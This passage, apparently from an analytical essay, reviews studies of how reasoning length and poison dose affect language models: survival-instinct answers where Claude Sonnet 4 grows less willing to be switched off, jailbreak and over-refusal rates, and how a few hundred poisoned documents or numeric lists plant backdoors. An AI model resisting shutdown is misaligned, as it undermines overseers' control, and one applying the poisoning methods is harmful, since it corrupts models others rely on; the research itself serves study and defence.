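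In another of Gema's tasks, models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As the requested budget grew, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors, and its errors increased. Giving the models the details and grades of 8 or 16 other students removed the decline in accuracy in almost every model. Because the researchers set both the budget and the number of examples, this is evidence for a specific mechanism, in which models that reason longer give more weight to weak predictors when the prompt contains nothing to check them against. Without examples, though, the effect of a larger budget varied by model, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved.

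### Logic puzzles

Each of the 200 puzzles gives clues about a group of people and their properties, and the model has to reason from these clues to work out, for example, where the designer is standing. The researchers estimate that filling in the largest grids without any wrong turns takes about 6,400 tokens, well below the largest budget.

| Task | Requested budget rises | Natural length rises |
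|---|---|---|
| Counting, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy falls from near 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Counting, DeepSeek R1, five distractors | No clear trend | Accuracy falls from 70% to 30% |
| Logic puzzles, nine models | Accuracy rises in four, no clear trend in five | Accuracy falls in all nine |

The results for requested budgets were less even than the summary suggests. Claude Opus 4 improved at first, got worse, and then recovered at the largest budgets. The study also describes R1 inconsistently, reporting a pronounced decline in the main text but a flat or noisy trend in the appendix.

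Four models solved more puzzles when the researchers asked for more reasoning, although each model's longer answers were worse than its shorter ones. Both results can be true if difficulties within a run cause the extra length. Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest reasoning and found that in the shortest, the model went directly from clue to clue, while in the longest, it tried every arrangement and doubted its earlier deductions, particularly when trying to resolve a contradiction. In a puzzle with a consistent solution, a contradiction often means that the model has already made a mistake, so the error would come before the extra length.

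Gema and colleagues prefer another explanation, that models allocate their reasoning badly without a set budget and that an explicit one may keep them from exploring aimlessly. If they are right, the request changes the kind of reasoning as well as its amount. The results for o3-mini suggest that the wording of the request matters. The model's accuracy rose with the budget when the instructions told it to use every token, and fell when they said it didn't have to.

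The two designs also covered different reasoning lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 wrote more on the puzzles when the prompt included no budget, so the experiment with requested budgets could have missed any harm that begins only at great length.

The curve for requested budgets is the relevant one for a developer deciding how much reasoning to allow, because it describes what happens when someone changes the setting. The natural-length curve can help a user spot wrong answers. An answer much longer than the model's other answers to the same question is more likely to be wrong, and the user can act on that without knowing the cause.

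### Willingness to be switched off

For the safety claim, Gema and colleagues used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour that might matter in advanced AI. They concentrated on Survival Instinct, a set of 953 questions. In one question, the developers tell the model that they have built a better assistant and will unplug the current one, and the model has to choose whether it is okay with that.

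The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% as the requested reasoning budget grew. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% or 72%. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With the largest budget, it often described reluctance about ending but questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

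For these questions, the study reports only results from prompts that request a set amount of reasoning, so the wording of the request could still be affecting the answers. A model told to spend thousands of tokens on how it feels about being unplugged may write introspective prose simply to reach that length. The milder instruction, which lets the model stop early, would help to test this, but Gema and colleagues report it only for the counting, grade and puzzle tasks.

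They report choosing Survival Instinct for its clear pattern after looking at all 15 sets. Testing nine models on each set gave 135 curves, about four in five of which were flat or noisy. With so many curves to choose from, the clearest pattern could be due to chance. If each flat curve had a 1% chance of looking like a clear trend, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of 135 independent flat curves would look like one.

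Chance is unlikely to explain this decline, however. A fall of 13 points over 953 questions is more than five standard errors, too large to be just the luckiest of 135 results. The selection is misleading mainly about how general the effect is. Someone who saw only Claude Sonnet 4's curve would expect longer reasoning to make models more attached to their own survival. But only Claude Sonnet 4, of the nine models, declined consistently on this task, and o3 and o3-mini clearly moved in the other direction. Gema and colleagues conclude in their detailed discussion that such effects depend on the model and the task, but the abstract's statement that extended reasoning "may amplify concerning behaviors" is easy to read as a broader claim.

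A confirmatory test would name the task, the model and the expected direction in advance. It would also use newly written questions, because 953 variations on one theme provide less independent evidence than 953 unrelated questions would.

The answers also may not measure self-preservation. The model must choose between two options, neither of which expresses uncertainty. In one of the study's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that choosing the unwilling answer let it convey its "intricate internal experience" honestly. An increase in such answers could therefore mean that longer reasoning produces more expressions of uncertainty, which the scoring counts as a desire to survive.

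*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which also forces a model to choose between continuing and stopping, treats the choice as a response within the test and not as proof of an objective, motive or intention. *SurvAIval* (2026) examines what agents with tools do, and distinguishes open objections, delay, covert acts such as misreporting results, and interventions such as cancelling the shutdown. It also records whether the shutdown or other desired step still happens, because an agent may object and then comply, or stall without objecting until the step never happens. An unwilling multiple-choice answer corresponds at most to an open objection, which is the easiest form for an overseer to notice. The fall to 47% therefore does not show whether Claude Sonnet 4 would have acted to prevent a shutdown.

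### More effort and safer answers

Other experiments found that more reasoning made a model much safer. Fu and colleagues, who scattered fragments of harmful requests through long texts, also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings. In their overall comparison, the share of safe answers was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The benefit depended on the length of the input:

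| Length of added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Without added text, the rate of safe answers is almost flat after medium effort, so a tester who used only short inputs would conclude that high effort was not worthwhile. The rate has less room to rise as it nears 100%, but that explains only part of the flattening. At 64,000 tokens, the odds of a safe answer rose about 2.5-fold between medium and high effort. The same increase in odds would have raised the short-input rate from 91% to about 96%, but that rate rose only to 92%.

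The benefit also seems to fade faster when the dose is measured in tokens rather than effort settings. The step up to medium effort added 38 points, and the step from medium to high added 16. But high effort used 599 tokens on average, compared with 220 for medium, so the second gain took many more tokens. Fu and colleagues calculate a gain of 22 points per 100 extra tokens for the first step and 4 for the second.

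The researchers assigned the effort setting, and the model gave fewer unsafe answers at high effort. Lost ability can't explain this improvement, because a model that reasons more should be better at piecing a harmful request together and carrying it out in full, which would have led to more unsafe answers.

Sorting by the length of reasoning can give the opposite impression. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity:

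| Complexity of the prompt | Average reasoning tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 371 | 9% |
| Level 2 | 712 | 36% |
| Level 3 | 1,096 | 58% |

The last two columns rise together, but the complexity of the prompts may be raising both.

Wei and colleagues conclude instead that the model reasoned too little about safety. At every level, sentences about safety made up a larger share of the reasoning when the model refused than when it complied, for example 55% compared with 27% at level 1. But this share is also self-selected. A model that is about to refuse will probably write more about safety whether or not those sentences cause the refusal.

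### Willingness to answer

More reasoning can also change how often a model attempts an answer at all. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, put factual questions to 14 models without access to outside sources, and told most of them to answer only when they were sure. They counted wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the product of two quantities:

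wrong answers = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

Suppose a model attempts 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. With more reasoning, it attempts 50 and gets 38 wrong. Its wrong answers have almost quadrupled, while its correct answers have risen from 10 to 12. All 28 additional wrong answers could be on questions it previously skipped, rather than on ones it previously answered correctly.

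GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like this. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its rate of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points from low to high reasoning effort. For 95% of the new wrong answers, the model had declined to answer at lower effort. In one example, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented support in between.

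Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, but here too this was mostly because they declined more questions. Of the wrong answers that disappeared on SimpleQA, 93% for Grok-3 mini and 89% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were replaced by declining to answer, and few by the right answer. Zhao and colleagues could not control reasoning length the same way for every model. For the R1-Distill and Qwen models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning. This lengthens the reasoning, but it also suggests that something may be wrong with the answer, which could encourage the model to decline.

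The same distinction matters for harmful requests, because a model that refuses more of everything will look safer on a test that contains only harmful ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, therefore tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the outcome differed, reasoning tended to make three models comply more with both types of prompt and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, so no model improved on both types.

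Some of the improvement Fu and colleagues measured in the larger GPT-OSS-120B could therefore come from a general increase in refusals. They could check this by scattering fragments of harmless instructions through the same long texts and measuring how often the model refuses them at each effort setting. In the two studies of GPT-OSS-20B, the model attempted more factual questions with longer reasoning but also refused more potentially harmful ones, so it is hard to describe the model as becoming either bolder or more cautious overall.

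Ri and colleagues also varied the dose more directly by stopping the reasoning at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its natural length and generating eight final answers from each stopping point. This method sets the amount of reasoning without asking the model to think harder, and it compares longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning. At 20%, the eight answers already agreed almost completely on whether to refuse. This is consistent with the small differences between answers with and without reasoning, though it does not by itself prove that the full reasoning would have led to the same outcome. Forcing the models to continue beyond their natural stopping point did not change the result.

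The outcome was largely predictable before any visible reasoning. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it complied with, the classifier ranked them correctly in 84% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Later sentences in the reasoning sometimes seemed to move towards refusal and then back towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. Many of the tokens counted in the dose may therefore have no influence on the response.

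This is consistent with the large effect of effort in Fu's experiment. When a single prompt contains the whole harmful request, the model can settle on an answer straight away. When the request is split into fragments, the model may recognise the harm only after reasoning to put them together. At low effort, the requests that needed the most deduction had the lowest share of safe answers, 21% compared with 31% for those in two simple parts. Both reached about 80% at high effort.

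None of these experiments varied the reasoning of a model released in 2026, and Ri's four models had at most about 20 billion parameters. To test whether the largest current models' answers are also determined early in their reasoning, a researcher could stop the reasoning at fixed points on both kinds of harmful request, and on harmless versions of each for comparison.

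## Reasoning length and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail differently. When asked the same question repeatedly, one may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives different wrong answers. Gema and colleagues had tested whether longer reasoning makes wrong answers more common. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, asked whether longer reasoning is also associated with less consistent wrong answers.

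"The Hot Mess of AI" examines how very capable AI will fail. It could systematically pursue goals that nobody intended, or it could be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. In every task tested, errors became less consistent as reasoning got longer, which the paper presents as evidence for the second possibility. But the models mostly determined the length of their own reasoning. When the researchers set the length, the relationship was weak, and for most models errors became slightly more consistent with longer reasoning.

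### Bias, variance and the variance share

*Bias* is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how far its individual answers scatter around their own average. If we measure error as a squared distance, the two add up:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error and call the result error incoherence. A plainer name is the *variance share*. It is zero if the model makes the same error every time.

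For a multiple-choice question, we can write the correct option as 1 and the others as 0, and do the same for each answer the model gives. Suppose that the correct option is A and the model chooses it in 40% of runs:

| Wrong answers | Average answer (A, B, C, D) | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Evenly B, C and D | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

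In the first row, bias² is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6², and the variance is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6². The total error is 1.20 in both rows because the model is wrong equally often.

The variance share also depends on how often the model is right. If all the wrong answers are the same, the share equals the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time and chooses B whenever it is wrong has a share of 0.90. A model that guesses at random among four options has a share of only 0.50. A model that is usually right can therefore have a high share even if its wrong answers never vary.

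In programming tasks, the researchers applied the formula to unit tests, small checks that a program either passes or fails. Because there are only two outcomes, the variance share for a single test equals the model's pass rate. A model that failed the test in every run, each time because of a different bug, would have a share of zero and count as perfectly systematic.

### Longer reasoning on harder questions

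The weakest of the study's three kinds of evidence comes from sorting questions by how long models reason about them on average. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They ran each task 30 times. The variance share rose with the average reasoning length or number of actions.

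This also sorts the questions by difficulty. The researchers use reasoning length as a proxy for difficulty, and accuracy fell as length rose. Difficulty alone can change the variance share, much as it produced a gradient in error rates in the invented example of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other five, so its variance share is zero. On each of 100 hard questions, it is right half the time and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option, so its share is 0.50. If it also reasons longer on the hard questions, the share will rise with length even if length has no effect.

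### Longer and shorter runs of the same question

To control for differences between questions, the researchers split the runs of each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the variance share was much higher in the longer runs. They found the same pattern in SWE-bench when they split the runs of each task by the number of actions.

Question difficulty cannot explain this gap. Average accuracy is also similar in both halves, which matters because the variance share depends on accuracy, but an average can hide changes on individual questions. Suppose that in its shorter runs, a model always gets one question right and always gives the same wrong answer to another. In its longer runs, it gets each question right half the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to that question. Accuracy is 50% in both halves, but the variance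 share rises from zero to 0.50. Comparing accuracy on each question would reveal this change.

The model still determines the dose, which is how long it reasons. Suppose that it understands a question in half of its runs and is confused in the other half. It chooses the right option, A, 60% of the time in both cases. When it understands the question, its wrong answers are all B. When it is confused, it reasons for longer, and its wrong answers are spread evenly across B, C and D. The variance share is then 0.60 in the shorter runs and 0.73 in the longer ones, even though the extra reasoning did not cause the spread.

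The prompts also varied across the 30 runs of each GPQA question, which used ten sets of example questions for three runs each. Some sets may have led a model both to reason longer and to choose different options.

A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety, suggests that the higher variance share in long runs comes from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can do so for almost any option. For example, a familiar rule of chemistry might lead to option A in two steps, while option C looks right only after a long chain of supposed exceptions. A person or language model that chose C would have reasoned for longer. The higher variance share would then not be evidence that models lose track of their reasoning.

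If this explanation is right, the correlation is real but means something different about models. The explanation is harder to apply to SWE-bench, where each test has only two outcomes. It also implies that giving a model more room to reason should make its answers more scattered, unless the model uses that room to correct itself.

### Reasoning budgets point the other way

The strongest evidence about the effect of length comes from runs in which the researchers assigned a reasoning budget. They used the low, medium and high settings of o3-mini and o4-mini, and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for all models except Sonnet 4. The change in variance share was much smaller than the gap between naturally longer and shorter runs.

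If longer reasoning itself made answers as inconsistent as the natural-length curve suggests, larger budgets should have clearly raised the variance share, provided that they lengthened the reasoning. The natural-length curve is therefore probably steep because of whatever made some runs long. The invented model that is sometimes confused can produce both results. If a larger budget adds 1,000 tokens to every run and clears up half of the confusion, the model's variance share over all runs falls from 0.70 to 0.66, even though the longest runs are still the least consistent.

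Judging by the results for assigned budgets, capping reasoning because of the natural-length curve would lower accuracy and, for most of these models, make errors slightly less consistent.

The evidence from budgets is still limited. The reduction was small and appeared in only two models, both from OpenAI. The companies do not publish how their reasoning settings work, so a larger budget may change how a model reasons as well as how much. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help models backtrack and correct mistakes. To look for a related pattern, they measured the density of the word "Wait" in Qwen3's reasoning. It had no clear relationship with the variance share on GPQA, but a higher density went with a higher share on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Correction could also offset harm from longer reasoning, making the total effect small even if length matters.

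Some other experiments with an assigned dose suggest such harm. Other researchers inserted "Wait" to keep a model reasoning, and its answers became more variable, though the word may make a model doubt a good answer. Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, with at most five million parameters, to approach the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. The variance share rose with the number of steps in all of them. But these models always chose the most probable token, so each would have taken the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance must have come from the different starting points, whereas the other tests measured inconsistency between repeated runs.

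A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, describes one way length could cause errors. A model may read an important fact early in a task and lose track of it over thousands of tokens. The post predicts that this causes most of the inconsistency in long runs, more than mistaken values or failures to look for missing information. It proposes repeating the fact just before the model decides. If the failures disappear, the model had the right values and knowledge but had lost track of the fact. The experiment would also need a control, an irrelevant reminder of the same length, in case any interruption helps.

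Ri and colleagues' method of generating final answers from fixed points in the reasoning could show whether the length or the inconsistency comes first. If runs that later became long already gave more varied answers at an early point, the inconsistency came before most of the length. If their answers began to vary only later, the extra reasoning would be a more plausible cause of the inconsistency.

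### Questions that a model can partly solve

The median split averages over all questions, which hides whether length matters equally on each. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this for accuracy in *To Think or Not to Think*. They collected 64 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then standardised the length of every answer against the correct answers to the same question:

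*z* = (length − mean length of correct answers) / standard deviation of those lengths

An answer with a *z* of 2 is therefore unusually long for that question, whether a typical correct answer takes 300 tokens or 3,000.

Length was related to accuracy mainly on partly solvable questions, those a model got right more than 25% and at most 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest when *z* was close to zero or slightly below it, and fell when answers were much shorter or longer. Accuracy stayed low on harder questions and high on easier ones at almost every length.

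He et al. did not measure consistency, but their result suggests a possible source of the gap in the median split. If a question has one common wrong answer and the model's accuracy is *p*, the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and highest when it is right half the time. Partly solvable questions therefore each contribute far more variance than the others. If length has little to do with answers outside this group, the aggregate curve describes a minority of questions in sets as easy as these.

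Saturation explains some of the difference between the groups. Depending on the model and the problem set, the model got 72% to 94% of the easy questions right all 64 times, so accuracy on those questions could not vary with length. He and colleagues sorted the questions by accuracy, which put most of the questions without any variation at the easy and hard ends.

The peak on partly solvable questions does not prove that an ideal length exists either, since it can appear whenever wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the lengths of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same mean, but the wrong answers have twice the standard deviation. Accuracy is then 67% at the mean length and 31% at two of the correct answers' standard deviations above or below it, even if length has no effect on whether an answer is correct.

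The researchers also changed length through training, by rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for correct answers and penalising long ones. Its reasoning became shorter and its accuracy improved on a notable share of the partly solvable questions. But the reward for correct answers could have caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, training the same model only for correctness raised its accuracy on one of the problem sets from 86.5% to 87.7% and shortened its answers by 27%, so shorter reasoning can be a side effect of getting better at mathematics.

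### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. In their hypothetical example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

A forecast like this can rely on the correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent errors, even if length doesn't cause the inconsistency, as long as harder tasks continue to go with both. But the share of error due to variance must distinguish accidents from the pursuit of a goal, and the pattern must hold for far more capable models on very different tasks.

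In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) disputes both assumptions but not the finding about reasoning length. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue harmful goals. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent.

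The variance share also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose a company's AI causes 1,000 unrelated accidents that cost $1,000 each, and also pursues a wrong goal that leads to ten failures costing $1 million each. The wrong goal accounts for about 1% of the failures but 91% of the cost.

A member of the research team replied that a model with so little bias would still be preferable, because any unintended goal would be less consistent between runs and over time. That holds if the test reveals the goal, but a model that behaved well during tests and pursued another goal afterwards would show almost no bias when tested. The team member counts such deception as bias, but a test can measure it only if the model behaves deceptively during the test.

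An agent with a stable goal can also behave in varied ways. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a player who always wants to win can have a high variance share.

The variance share also isn't a fixed property of a model, because averaging several answers reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. In the earlier example with wrong answers spread over three options, averaging ten answers at a time would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and the variance share from 0.60 to 0.13. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance this way. They note that it is often impractical when an AI takes actions that can't be undone. Where it is practical, the remaining errors will be mostly systematic.

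RobertM mainly objects to the reported results on model size. The study's abstract emphasises that larger models were less consistent in several settings. But in Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In their revised summary, the researchers call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent. These results give little support to a forecast about much more capable models, except that greater size alone may not make their errors consistent.

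The team accepted some of the criticism. One member wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. A later version limits this claim to their failures.

Hägele and colleagues also state a limit that considerably weakens the forecast. Their method needs tasks with well-defined targets, such as a correct option or a passed test, so it reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They believe training did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing in their tasks, but they worry that where it does, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. Most of the tests therefore gave an unintended goal little opportunity to appear. For example, a model that gets a chemistry question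 wrong has probably made a mistake rather than pursued an unintended goal, even if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

The Survival Instinct questions come closer to testing for an unwanted goal. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every run. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest. An answer about disconnection is also weak evidence of what a model would do.

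A researcher could test the forecast more directly by training a model to pursue a known unintended goal, then assigning it tasks of different lengths but equal difficulty. If its failures served that goal less often on longer tasks, length would be making its pursuit of the goal less coherent.

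## Number and share of poisoned training samples

Researchers who study poisoned training data can decide exactly how much poison to add, whereas a model largely determines how long it reasons. They must choose whether to measure the dose as the number of poisoned samples or as a share of all the training data. For large models, the two measures lead to very different conclusions about safety.

*Data poisoning* means putting samples into a model's training data to teach it unwanted behaviour. *Pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, uses text largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Attackers may want to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

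### Why percentages seemed reassuring

Zhang, Rando and colleagues gave their doses as percentages in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that contained up to 0.1% poison. One backdoor, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger, survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant, even when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens. But every model learned from the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

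Suppose one million poisoned tokens are enough to produce some effect in a model trained on 100 billion tokens. For the same effect in a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but still only one million if the number matters. It would be reassuring if the share mattered, because developers train larger models on more data, which would dilute the poison. According to Anthropic, earlier work on pretraining typically assumed that attackers control a percentage of the data.

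### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice their usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data, and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

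The backdoor again made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model seems to be choosing from. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. The researchers compared the perplexity of text written with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

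With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, the shares were:

| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
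| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

No single percentage of poisoned training data separates the successful attacks from the failed ones, because a share of 0.0014% was too small to work on the smallest model, while a share almost nine times smaller worked on the largest.

However, model size and the amount of clean data rise together in this table. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn something, which could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data help to rule this out, because they change the amount of clean data but not the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three cases, although the clean data varied fourfold. The 2-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. The two larger sizes had no such check.

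Of the three doses Souly and colleagues tried, 250 documents was the lowest that succeeded, and the true minimum may be lower. In each successful run, the effect stayed near zero for roughly the first 100 documents or more and then rose steeply. The backdoor's strength varied more across model sizes than its presence did. With 250 documents, the smallest model's perplexity rose last and ended about 240 points higher, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

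Documents may not be the right unit either. The poisoned documents were all similar in length, so the number of poisoned tokens rose with the number of documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker with only one web page could make the page longer. The experiment can't show whether one very long document would work as well as 250 short ones.

### Samples, batches and training steps

Training processes samples in groups called *batches*. After each batch, it adjusts the model's weights once, and this adjustment is called a *step*. Two data sets with the same number of poisoned samples can therefore differ in how many steps include poisoned samples.

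Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switched the language of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from English to German. They resumed pretraining from a halfway point and separately varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

How often poisoned batches appeared made little difference to the number of poisoned samples the model needed to learn the backdoor, as long as the share of poisoned samples in each of those batches stayed the same. When that share was higher, the model needed more poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and a batch with a higher share uses more poisoned samples in each step.

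Each batch in this experiment had 1,024 samples. If a model needed 20 poisoned steps, it would need about 2,000 poisoned samples at a density of 10% and about 10,000 at 50%. The measured difference was smaller because denser batches also slightly reduced the number of poisoned steps needed. The best measure seems to lie between samples and steps. In the main experiment, the choice of measure hardly matters, since 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens would rarely land in the same batch.

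Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. An automated search for a formula that fits the results gave

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the data set and *β* is the number of poisoned samples. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned samples among 1,000 and 20 among 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data can lead the search to a different formula, but any reasonable fit would show a weak effect of total size.

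Other training choices mattered much more. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers divided the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, by 16. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. The finding that clean data hardly dilutes poison therefore applies to data in random order.

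Poison without a trigger may follow a different rule, because it competes with clean text about the same subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred an answer that the poison promoted. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens. This gradual increase differs from the sudden appearance of Souly's backdoors. The number and share of poisoned tokens rise together, so these results can't show which one matters. Sensitivity to a given share may also change during training, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found with gibberish and language switching.

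### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poisoned samples did almost nothing by themselves but created a backdoor when the researchers added clean samples of the same kind. Clean data can therefore matter, and a data set that consists only of poison is not always the worst case.

The researchers' main experiment builds on *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as its favourite colour. The copy never answered in German, whether or not the question mentioned Michael.

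Next, they kept the same 5,000 poisoned lists and added clean ones, which Qwen3-8B had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. Adding 100,000 clean lists reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%. The model still gave German answers to 72% of Michael's questions and answered everyone else in English.

The researchers also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was 0% again when all of them were. The position of the peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate was 36.7% at a 30% share and highest at 35%. The fall to zero matters more than the exact peak, because someone who tested only a fully poisoned set would have concluded that the poisoned lists were harmless.

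### Controls for training steps and the amount of poison

Adding clean data also lengthens training, since Clarke and colleagues went through every data set ten times. To control for this, they trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it still gave no German answers. They also replaced the clean lists with poisoned ones, for a total of 100,000 poisoned lists, twenty times the original dose. The rate of German answers in these runs peaked at 4% and was about the same for unfamiliar names as for Michael.

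These controls cover only the two ends of the curve, but they make it very unlikely that extra steps or extra number lists caused the rise. The content of the clean data also mattered, since the rate was 0% when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists. The rate was also 0% when the researchers removed the names from every sample, so the effect depended on something that distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

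The number of poisoned samples still mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, the results were:

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

This curve resembles Souly's, with a minimum dose followed by a steep rise. But the minimum depended on the batch size, and the number of poisoned steps cannot explain why. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 16, roughly 4,800 steps would include poison, and the model never learned the backdoor. With batches of 256, about 2,800 steps would include poison, yet the rate reached 24% in two of three runs. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs about one poisoned sample per batch. That can't be a general rule, because Souly's pretraining runs almost certainly had far fewer per batch.

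Too much clean data could also weaken a small dose. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates were 10% to 24% with 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, and 0% to 6% with 100,000 or 200,000, though there were only two runs at each amount. Adding clean data can evidently strengthen a poison up to a point and then weaken it.

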